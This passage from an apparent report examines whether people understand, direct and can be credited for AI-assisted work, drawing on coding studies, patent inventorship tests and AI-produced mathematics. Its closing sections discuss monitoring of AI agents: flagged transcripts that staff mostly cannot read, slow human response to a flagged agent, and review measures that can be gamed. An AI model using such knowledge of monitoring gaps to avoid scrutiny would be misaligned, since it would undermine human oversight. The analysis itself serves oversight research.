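| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
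| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the people who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the top group had the AI write their code, just as the 39 percent group did, and scored more than twice as high while spending less than five minutes longer.

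The developers knew a quiz was coming and took it right after the tasks. People at work rarely expect a quiz, so they may learn less. Anthropic also expects a larger effect from coding agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant does.

### Understanding one's own code

A developer could fail a quiz on Trio and still know their own program well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood their own programs after building a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code with most of it hidden.

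The agent users' games met more of the requirements, but the users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large difference. They knew they understood less but preferred the agent anyway, and one wrote that they "didn't have to think at all."

Half of the questions tested memory, for example by asking students to pick out the functions in their code. The students who used an agent did worse on three of the four types of question. They did not do worse at predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the best test of understanding. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people forget or never notice what an agent wrote than that they can't reason about it.

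The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better on average because they started from better code, but they did worse after the researchers accounted for that.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the students who approved file by file had also done better on a web programming test before the experiment. The six students who asked the agent for explanations averaged 64 percent, about the same as those who pasted in the instructions, so asking did not appear to help. Many students did more than one of these things, so the groups overlap.

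*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared AI-assisted code with code that people had written alone and code they had never seen. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, using a ready-made solution for the third.

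Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 percent in code they had made with AI and 66.9 percent in code they had not seen before. Prompting a chatbot and fitting its answers together therefore gave them a fair understanding of the result, though not as good as writing it themselves. For small programs, that loss of understanding is worth accepting, because the chatbot cut the average writing time from about 25 minutes to 15 and looking for errors afterwards took only 30 seconds longer.

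People's understanding might not be as good for a large system, or for code they return to after a year. The participants' programs had all passed the researchers' tests before anyone planted errors, so passing tests did not show how well participants knew their code. One participant described their check as "tests pass, zap, done". Other small experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

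### The essay study and its critics

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of AI and understanding, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Education Week (2025) reports that 83 percent of that group could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 percent in the other two groups. The researchers called the long-term harm of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

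Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in their *Comment on* the study that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Only 18 people took part in the final session, when the ChatGPT users wrote without help and the people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The commentators also say the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. The study's paper also gives opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the final session.

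The brain recordings would be hard to interpret even if the statistics were sound. Kosmyna says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged or that they are overwhelmed.

The difference in quoting is too large to dismiss, but quoting is a poor measure of understanding, because a person can forget every sentence of an essay and still defend its argument. The researchers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers, according to Stanković and colleagues. The search-engine group could quote as well as the group with no tools, so using an outside aid did not by itself impair memory. The ChatGPT group may have done worse because many of them pasted in text they had hardly read.

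### Larger studies point both ways

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several larger experiments. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI than students who had never had it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions, improved even more in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In a smaller experiment, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

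Another experiment had the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

Part of the harm in such experiments may be that people become less patient. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. After the researchers removed the AI, those who had used it solved 76 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 89 percent for those who had worked without it throughout. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems, some of which they may have been able to solve.

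Fan concludes that the outcome seems to depend on who does the thinking, but that no experiment has yet established this. Researchers can randomly assign people a chatbot that gives hints, but they can't make people think about the hints. The large records of AI use don't show what people have learned. We therefore can't assume that a person who used AI doesn't understand the work, or that a person who submitted good work does.

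### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Learners who use AI may fail to gain a skill, and experienced people who use it could lose one they already have. The main evidence for this loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. If this happened because the doctors had become less skilled, it is a worrying drop for such a short time.

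However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. The centres might also have started using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the colonoscopies without it. The size of the drop is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

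The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI. AI may also help people learn the same procedure. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors, so this evidence is also weak. AI may teach beginners what to look for while making experts less watchful, but neither study can show that.

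### Twice as much code and no more reverts

If programmers understood AI-assisted code much less well, more of it might fail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for more failures at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests (proposed code changes).

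Monthly pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI increased a developer's output by about 46 percent. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

This is good evidence that the code worked, at least in the short term, but much weaker evidence that anyone understood it. Developers revert a change after noticing that it has caused a problem, so code that runs properly stays in place even if nobody can explain it. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that developers fix with a new change and faults that nobody has found yet. A steady share of a larger number of changes also means more reverts overall.

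The changes in code review are more informative. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, so by the end nearly a third had no human reviewer who could have understood them. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code closely and found nothing wrong. AI-authored changes also took about 20 percent longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and drew slightly more human comments. The reviewers who did look at them were evidently not approving everything without reading it. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, so they probably didn't understand each one as well as before.

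Similar changes may be happening at AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, though this gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who submitted the code. Among people running fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

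Understanding the code seems to matter more when a company has to explain a failure to a customer, or decide whether an agent's proposed repair fixes the cause or only hides the symptom. For a reset button, it may be enough that the code works and an AI reviewer has checked it.

### Can reviewing keep a reviewer skilled?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them to do so. Pilots who rarely fly by hand face this problem when the autopilot disconnects, and programmers who spend their days approving code may face it too.

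People seem to learn to recognise errors partly by making them. That would explain why Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in debugging, which is one of the skills reviewers of AI-written code most need. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, five participants said their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors. But reviewing also gives people practice in reading code. The programming experiments described here lasted hours at most, and nobody has followed full-time reviewers for years to find out which skills they keep.

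A senior engineer who passes a test of understanding today may have learned the necessary skills before AI did most of the coding, so the result is weak evidence of whether the job would produce another engineer as good. The finished work doesn't show understanding either. Balepur and colleagues found that novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as experts did, but understood their code less well.

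The usual reply is that expertise can move to a higher level, as it did with earlier tools. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let professionals move from calculation to better bookkeeping and tax strategy. Most people would agree that an accountant who is slow at long division can still understand a company's accounts. Similarly, an engineer could let software do the arithmetic for a bracket and concentrate on what loads the pump will put on it.

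This reply is strongest when the tool is reliable and its users know what they can safely ignore. An AI system, unlike a calculator, may invent a tax rule, and someone has to know enough to notice. The quiz on Trio did not test code writing, but the developers with AI still scored lower on the skills that were supposed to remain useful.

Fan also objects that, while schools adapted to earlier machines by teaching the more demanding work those machines couldn't do, AI can do much of that work too. In a study of about 575,000 student conversations with an AI assistant, the kinds of thinking students delegated most were creating and analysing.

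Lichtman and Tao's work on the AI-generated Erdős proof shows what expertise at a higher level can look like. However, both learned mathematics before AI could write such proofs, and we do not yet know whether someone who starts out with AI can become as good at judging them.

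## Would inventorship tests pick out the people who direct and understand the work?

An inventorship test would make a good general standard if the people who passed it were also the people who directed and understood the work. One way to check this is to imagine several people who use the same AI system in very different ways, and ask which of them would pass each legal test.

### Four engineers and a bracket

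An engineer's AI system designs a bracket to hold a pump to a wall. Ana, Ben, Cora and Dev each handle the design as the engineer in a separate version of this story.

Ana asks for a bracket, glances at the drawing and accepts it.

Ben makes the same request but spends a week studying the drawing. He reruns the stress calculations, works out what each rib does, and can say how much vibration would crack the steel. He looks for a better design, doesn't find one, and rightly changes nothing.

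Cora notices that the steel would tear around one of the bolt holes and devises an unusual collar that prevents it. She doesn't know why the rest of the bracket is shaped the way it is.

Dev approves 400 AI-designed parts a day, including this one, and can veto any of them. In an eight-hour day, that gives him 72 seconds per part.

Suppose the bracket is new enough to patent, no other human helped, and all four engineers have the power to reject it. The table applies the main tests to the engineers. Some of these tests don't cover brackets, so the journal row is based on a hypothetical article about the design, and the last two rows are based on a hypothetical case in which the same four people handle loan applications in the same way.

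| Test | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents, 2024 guidance (withdrawn) | No: she only stated the problem | No: he added nothing to the design | Probably, if every claim includes the collar | No: overseeing AI is not inventing |
| US patents, 2025 guidance | No: she had a goal and barely looked at the solution | Unsettled: he knows every feature, but the software supplied them | Unsettled: she conceived the collar but not the rest | No: he has no time to form a definite idea of each part |
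| US copyright in the drawing | No: a prompt gives too little control | No: endorsing an output is not authorship | Unsettled: her changes may be too functional to count as creative | No: approval adds no expression |
| Medical journals' authorship rules | No: she did nothing substantial and can't review the work critically | Probably: his analysis counts, and he can answer for the work | Unsettled: she helped with the design but can review only part of it | No: approval is only one of four criteria |
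| Meaningful human control | No: she doesn't know when to use her power | Yes: he understands the design and can stop it | Only over the bolt hole | Unsettled: he has power but little time to learn when to use it |
| Human involvement under the GDPR | No: she applies the result without considering the data | Yes: he may agree with the software after a real review | Unsettled: she changed the result but overlooked relevant data | Unsettled: he has authority, but the law sets no minimum time |
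| Oversight under the EU's AI Act | No: she lacks the competence | Yes, if his employer also supports him | Unsettled: she is competent on one point | Unsettled: the Act does not mention time |

The inventorship tests have some use because they exclude Ana and Dev, who contributed least and do badly on almost every test. They go wrong with Ben and Cora, who did real work. Under the 2024 test, Cora is probably an inventor and Ben is not, but Ben would be a much better person to put in charge of the bracket. If a rib started to crack, he would know what it meant. Cora might not notice, even if her own collar had shifted the load onto that rib.

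Inventorship depends on what a person added to the work, but a careful reviewer can rightly add nothing. Any test that requires a person to have added something will therefore miss some of the best reviewers.

The mathematician Filip Najman is close to a real-life Ben. *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (Najman, 2026) settles a classification problem in number theory that he had told colleagues was out of reach. In mid-October 2026 he asked AI whether the problem could be solved. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics in the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it, repeated the relevant computations and drafted the paper. Najman then went through the draft line by line and rewrote most of it. He writes, "I understand it completely," and takes full responsibility for it.

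Najman also has AI-generated proofs for four harder cases. He plans to combine three of them with this result in a longer paper once he has fully understood and verified them. Unlike Ben, he changed a good deal of the text, but the argument came mostly from the software. He would get little credit for the argument under an origination test, although readers would want someone like him to have checked the proof.

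Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, was closer to Ana's position. He asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude's first 650 ideas failed, so he told it to try again. It coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the problem. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude get past its early doubts. He may well have caused the result, but a test of conception would rightly exclude him because he supplied none of the mathematics.

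### Could Ben become the inventor by studying the design?

Ben clearly fails the 2024 test, but he might pass on the lenient reading of the 2025 guidance, which requires only that a person end up with a complete idea of the invention. The USPTO says that conception depends on being able to describe an invention with particularity, and after his week of study Ben could describe every feature that way. The guidance doesn't explicitly require the ideas to have begun with him.

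Some lawyers read the USPTO's guidance as suggesting that recognising and appreciating an AI system's output may now be enough for inventorship (Mondaq, *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*). On that reading, a scientist who picks one promising compound from the software's suggestions could be its inventor, even if their main contribution was selection and interpretation.

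Other parts of the guidance count against Ben. It still defines conception as the "formation in the mind of the inventor" of the complete idea, and Ben's idea seems to have come from a drawing. It also includes a rule that to patent a new plant variety, a person must have contributed to creating it, as well as having appreciated that it was unique and reproduced it. The USPTO says this rule still applies when AI helps to create the plant. If the same principle applied to brackets, Ben's appreciation of the design would not make him its inventor. But the rule comes from decisions about the plant-patent statute, so a court would not have to extend it to machines.

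Ben's case has a more damaging practical problem. Suppose a trainee had studied the same file just as carefully a day earlier. If knowing every feature is enough, the trainee conceived the bracket first, and Ben has only learned about someone else's invention. A dozen colleagues could each become an inventor by reading the drawing, without changing it or speaking to one another. Courts seem very unlikely to accept that result.

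The older cases also used the requirement of complete knowledge more narrowly. In *Burroughs Wellcome*, the court used it to decide whether people working on a solution had finished forming it, not whether reading a solution made someone its inventor. When one person learned a complete solution from another, the other person was the inventor, so courts did not need to say where the idea had to begin. That question matters when the idea comes from AI, because AI can't be an inventor.

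Ben should therefore probably fail, because complete knowledge is necessary for conception but not sufficient. A June 2026 article by the law firm Sterne Kessler reaches a similar conclusion about an automated laboratory that discovers a useful enzyme mutation, where a human presses "start" and reviews the answer at the end. The firm says this may be a "no-inventor case", in which the owner could not lawfully name anyone as the inventor. Ben contributed no more to the invention than that person did, although he reviewed far more. The question is still open, however. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* finds "little clarity" in US law about the position of people who recognise something unexpected in an AI system's results, or who select, test or refine them.

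Ben would have a better argument that he had conceived something if he added an unnecessary feature to the bracket and included it in the claims. The bracket would be no safer, and might be worse. Because the test encourages a good reviewer to interfere with a sound design, it is a poor guide to whether the reviewer did the job well.

### What carries over from inventorship law

The most useful principle is that stating a problem does not count as solving it. This excludes Ana, and it would make as much sense in a university or a consulting firm. A student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot has not worked out an argument, and a manager who asks a chatbot for a plan to cut costs has not devised the plan. Professional bodies could adopt this principle without the rest of patent law.

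Patent law's practice of judging each claim separately is also valuable. Cora's contribution is hard to describe as a whole but easy to describe in parts, because she solved only the problem with the bolt hole. Her employer could let her sign for the collar and ask somebody like Ben to sign for the bracket. The employer would need both signatures, since two parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Patent law doesn't need to address that danger, because it judges the parts in order to assign credit.

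The requirement that an inventor be able to say exactly what the invention is could be adapted too. A reviewer who can't do this for the work they approved has probably not reviewed it. But the description would have to cover more than patent law requires, because Cora could copy the measurements of every rib from the drawing. To show that she understood the ribs, she would also have to explain, without asking the software, what they were for and how they might fail.

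Finally, courts don't accept an inventor's own word about what was in their mind, and the same caution is reasonable for anyone who says they understood an AI system's work. Najman's statement that he understands his paper completely is believable, partly because he is holding back the results he has not yet verified, but it is still his own account. People can sincerely overestimate how much they took in from a fluent explanation.

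### What does not carry over

Patent offices can trust the names on a form because most patents never lead to a dispute. Rich and Borella (2025) expect the USPTO to give inventorship little attention, both when it examines applications and when it reviews granted patents. If a safety regulator presumed that everyone who signed a drawing had understood it, it would accept that Dev understood all 400 parts he signed in a day.

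Inventorship is usually scrutinized seriously when a competitor has money at stake, which may be years after the invention. By then, witnesses have forgotten things and the product has long been on sale. That delay is tolerable in a property dispute, because a court can still decide who owns what, but it is much too late for finding out whether anybody checked the bracket. The burden of proof also falls on the wrong party for oversight. Sterne Kessler notes that someone who challenges inventorship in a US district court needs clear and convincing evidence. After an accident, it would be fairer to expect the company to show that its reviewer did a proper job than to expect the injured person to prove that the reviewer didn't.

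Inventorship law also gives people a reason to exaggerate their part. A valuable patent may depend on naming a human inventor, and the AI system won't dispute that person's claim. Penalties apply only if somebody discovers the misstatement. A court can then invalidate a patent that names the wrong people, and Rich and Borella warn that it may refuse to enforce one whose owner deliberately misrepresented the inventors.

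Sterne Kessler's advice shows how this pressure affects even lawyers who take the rules seriously. The firm warns that naming a person who did not conceive the invention makes matters worse. It recommends that scientists write down the problem, their design criteria and their reasons before they use AI, which is good practice for anyone. It also wants these notes written in a way that "supports a human inventorship narrative". It suggests that companies might require scientists to complete a set number of rounds with the AI, perhaps five or ten, before requesting a patent. It also advises companies to consider keeping only some of the record, because an opponent could use a detailed prompt log against the inventor.

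The firm says the minimum is meant to make scientists engage with the problem, and it may do so for some of them. But Ana could reach ten rounds by asking for another bracket nine times, which the US Copyright Office would call re-rolling the dice, while Ben might need only one round. A partial log is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn what happened, since the missing entries may be the ones that show the software had the idea. For an oversight regime, Rich and Borella's advice to keep the prompts and replies is clearly the better rule, because an organisation investigating an accident needs the unflattering parts of the record.

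The tests also don't depend on how much harm a failure could cause. The standard for conceiving a toy car's transaxle is the same as for a part in a heart pump. That is reasonable for inventors, since a clever toy is still an invention. But people should expect a reviewer to understand more when the danger is greater. Dev might reasonably spend 72 seconds on a coat hook, but spending so little time on a bracket above a hospital bed could be reckless.

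### Can anyone separate the human and AI contributions?

All of these tests assume that somebody can work out who contributed what. Mukherjee and Chang think this is often impossible. They first made their case in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), and in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) they argue that modern AI systems have "fluid agency". The systems' behaviour is partly random, changes in response to the user, and adapts to the situation. The user's next request then depends on what the system did last.

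Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a climate report analyzing what it would cost to reduce emissions. The system reads recent research and shifts the focus to the ethics of adapting to climate change. If the user likes the new focus and develops it over many further exchanges, it may be hard to say whose idea the final argument was. They call this "unmappability", meaning that nobody can reliably attribute particular elements of the work to the human or the machine.

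They argue against tests based on origin because a rule that needs to separate human from AI contributions fails when the two are inseparable, and a preliminary test to identify those cases would be unworkable in ordinary practice. They conclude that when the origin is still unclear after reasonable record-keeping, the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent. Patent rights would then depend on whether a person orchestrated the work and put the invention into practice, even if AI supplied the crucial insight. For harm, they would use strict or no-fault liability instead of looking for an individual cause.

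The objection is strongest for long, informal collaborations. A consultant who exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot may not remember whether they or the chatbot first suggested the main recommendation. Even a full log might not settle the question, because an AI system's suggestion can come from a hint in the user's question.

But people who work closely with AI can often say precisely what it did. *Chowla's non-vanishing conjecture over $\mathbb{F}_q(T)$* (2026), a number theory paper, says that its new ideas are the authors' own and lists three places where AI helped carry them out. AI first worked out parts of two proofs, which the authors then rewrote, and it supplied an "elegant trick" in a third. *Golod–Shafarevich for arithmetic surfaces* (2026) describes a much more entangled project, in which the authors worked intensively with several AI systems for five days. It still credits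 AI with identifying a decisive limit on the number of obstacles at each step of the construction, and with then working out how to answer two further open questions.

The Golod–Shafarevich authors classify their project as work to which humans and AI both contributed essential parts. The category comes from *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the paper on DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia. The label is coarse, but it indicates whether a decisive part came from a person, which is what a test of origination has to establish and can be determined without tracing every sentence.

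These examples are limited because the authors are describing their own work and may remember their own ideas more generously than the software's. Mathematics also divides neatly into lemmas and theorems, which makes contributions easier to trace than in a marketing strategy. So Mukherjee and Chang are probably right about some kinds of work, but they haven't shown that tracing contributions is hopeless in general. Their own condition is that people first make reasonable efforts to keep records, and in many cases those records could show who contributed what.

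Two of the three parts of a meaningful contribution, direction and understanding, don't depend on tracing where ideas came from. An assessor can ask Ben today why the ribs are there, and his answer will be just as good if nobody knows who thought of them. The assessor can also check whether he had the authority to reject the design. Being unable to trace ideas is a serious problem for deciding who originated them, a smaller one for judging direction, and almost no problem for judging understanding.

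The proposed solution would also be a poor test of a person's contribution, because it wouldn't distinguish Ana from Ben. If Ana requested the bracket and had a workshop build it, she might count as the person who orchestrated it and put it into practice. That may be a reasonable way to decide who owns the bracket, which is the purpose of Mukherjee and Chang's rule. They call it a pragmatic default and don't suggest that it measures merit.

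At the other extreme, Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand, and credit only what is left. This avoids some arguments about who typed what. But it depends on how good the tools are, as does crediting people for being irreplaceable. It would also be a mistake to judge reviewers this way. Ben's check was worth having even if another AI system could have repeated his stress calculations. People want a second check partly because it may reproduce the first result.

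### Two mathematical results from 2026

Two recent mathematical results are test cases for these ideas, since AI did most of the difficult thinking in both. Nobody can patent a mathematical result as such, so the cases illustrate only what the humans did, not whether the work is patentable.

The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that assumption with a faster method. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

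Under an inventorship test, clearly no human originated the algorithm. The researchers who improved the presentation did not supply the solution. Those who built the model were in the same position as Maverick, the engineer in the patent office's example who oversaw the training of a general-purpose system. One strength of the American approach is that it allows this conclusion. The German court looks for any human who influenced the result, and would have found one.

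But the answer leaves out how much the people involved understood, which is what a reader of the paper would most want to know about them. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". People also did little of the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that AI models wrote the formal proof in Lean, that other instances of the same models reviewed it, and that AI also compared it with the printed version. The algorithm can be correct even if no one at Anthropic can explain it. Still, Hexagon's label describes the humans' position better than a finding that there was no inventor, because that finding would be the same if they had understood every line.

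The human contribution to the second result is harder to describe. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one of their predictions, that a certain part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2 across a large family of number systems.

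A team of AI agents called Cogentic did the work with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports DeepMind's statement that the system made both the first discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. "Guidance" is vague enough to cover both a mathematician suggesting the key step and messages of encouragement like Jarred Sumner's.

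A more detailed account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), clarifies the order of events. Cogentic first proved that the average grows very slowly at most, then that it stays below a fixed limit. The researchers pushed it to look for the exact value, and it found one. Pagano understood enough of the argument to extract its central idea only after that. The original proof dealt only with the number 5, but he turned the idea into a method that applies to every odd prime and gave the method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of a classic theorem from 1971 and to prove the main results of a second paper.

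The answer differs for each stage of the work. If this account is complete, Pagano did not originate the first proof, because asking for an exact value sets a goal but does not provide a solution. He did originate the general method, even though he based it on the software's proof, just as an inventor can improve someone else's machine. His share in the later theorems is less certain. The method was probably a significant contribution to them, which would have been enough under the 2024 guidance. But under the stricter test of conception, an approach that still leaves the proofs to be found might be only a research plan.

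Inventorship law would give Pagano no credit for understanding the first proof, though this understanding allowed him to contribute an idea of his own. For some time, he was in Ben's position, studying finished work he had not created. The general method is also good evidence that he had understood the first proof, since it is hard to extend an argument one can't follow. Ben's week of study left no such evidence because the bracket did not need to change, so somebody would have to ask him what he had learned.

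## How could human contribution be measured directly?

An employer could test reviewers like Ben and Dev much as airports and laboratories already test their staff. But it should first check that the workflow lets reviewers affect the result, because testing them is pointless otherwise.

### Does the workflow let the person matter?

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies workflows with an idea from the theory of computation. It treats the software as a machine that sometimes pauses, puts a question to a person and carries on with the answer. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Being able to halt the machine doesn't count, because halting produces no output. The paper distinguishes three set-ups:

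- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions, so the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks several real questions, possibly with no fixed limit, and works on each answer before asking the next.

When a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, choosing one is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver and the planner work out the destination, departure time and stops together.

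Counting questions is not enough to identify the set-up. A planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions looks very interactive, but it could get the same information by asking the driver to pick from a list of 2²⁰ (just over a million) routes. Such a list would be unusable. Software can also ask questions and ignore the answers. An auditor could check for this by changing one answer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes. If the output is partly random, the auditor would have to repeat the test many times.

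The paper favours involved interaction because it gives people the most influence and shows them some of the intermediate steps. That is a good reason to prefer it for directing the work. But if Ben can only veto the bracket, his set-up is trivial monitoring, and he is still the best safeguard of the four engineers. The paper accepts that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Its classification describes what a person could do, so an employer still has to find out what they actually do.

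A workflow can also prevent reviewers from seeing most of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Software helps select those 50, so they may well be the most worrying ones, but staff can't find problems in the rest, however skilled they are.

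If the person does have some influence, an employer can use several measures to learn what they do with it.

| Measure | What it mainly tests | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether a real review was possible | Leave the file open |
| Override rate | Direction | Overrule harmless cases to reach a target |
| Net contribution | Understanding and direction together | Take the easiest cases |
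| Seeded errors | Understanding, and direction if the reviewer must stop the work | Learn what planted errors look like |
| Explaining the work back | Understanding | Rehearse the AI's explanation |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Direction, and origination if the first answer contains the solution | Enter a placeholder |
| Logs of prompts and edits | Origination, and some direction | Leave out the awkward parts |

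### Review time

Review time is most useful for showing that nobody could have reviewed the work properly. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

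Review time is much less informative once it is long enough to be plausible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a claim. With the assistant, reviewers spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display also helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Review times alone would not show this difference in accuracy between the two tools.

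To measure direction, the employer should time how long a person's decision takes to change what the system does. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. The reviewer reacted quickly, but the agent could have done a lot of damage before the review had any effect.

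### Override rates and net contribution

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate. It says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This test is too strict for small samples. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer has seen 100, there is a 90 percent chance that the AI made no errors in those cases.

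A reasonable-looking override rate can also be misleading. Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 decisions and gets 80 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 60 decisions, correcting 30 errors and making 30 correct decisions wrong. There are still 80 wrong decisions, so accuracy remains at 96 percent.

The reviewer's **net contribution** is the accuracy of the reviewer and the AI together minus the accuracy of the AI alone. Here it is zero, even though an override rate of 3 percent suggests that the reviewer is attentive.

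If *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, the reviewer's net contribution is *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. In the example, the reviewer corrects 37.5 percent of the errors and spoils about 1.6 percent of the right answers. The two effects cancel out because there are 24 times as many right answers as wrong ones. To improve on this AI, a reviewer has to be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

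A better AI makes this harder. Suppose its accuracy rises to 99 percent and the reviewer works exactly as before. In the next 2,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects seven or eight of the 20 errors but changes about 31 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls to about 97.8 percent. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now makes the results worse, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did when the AI was confident.

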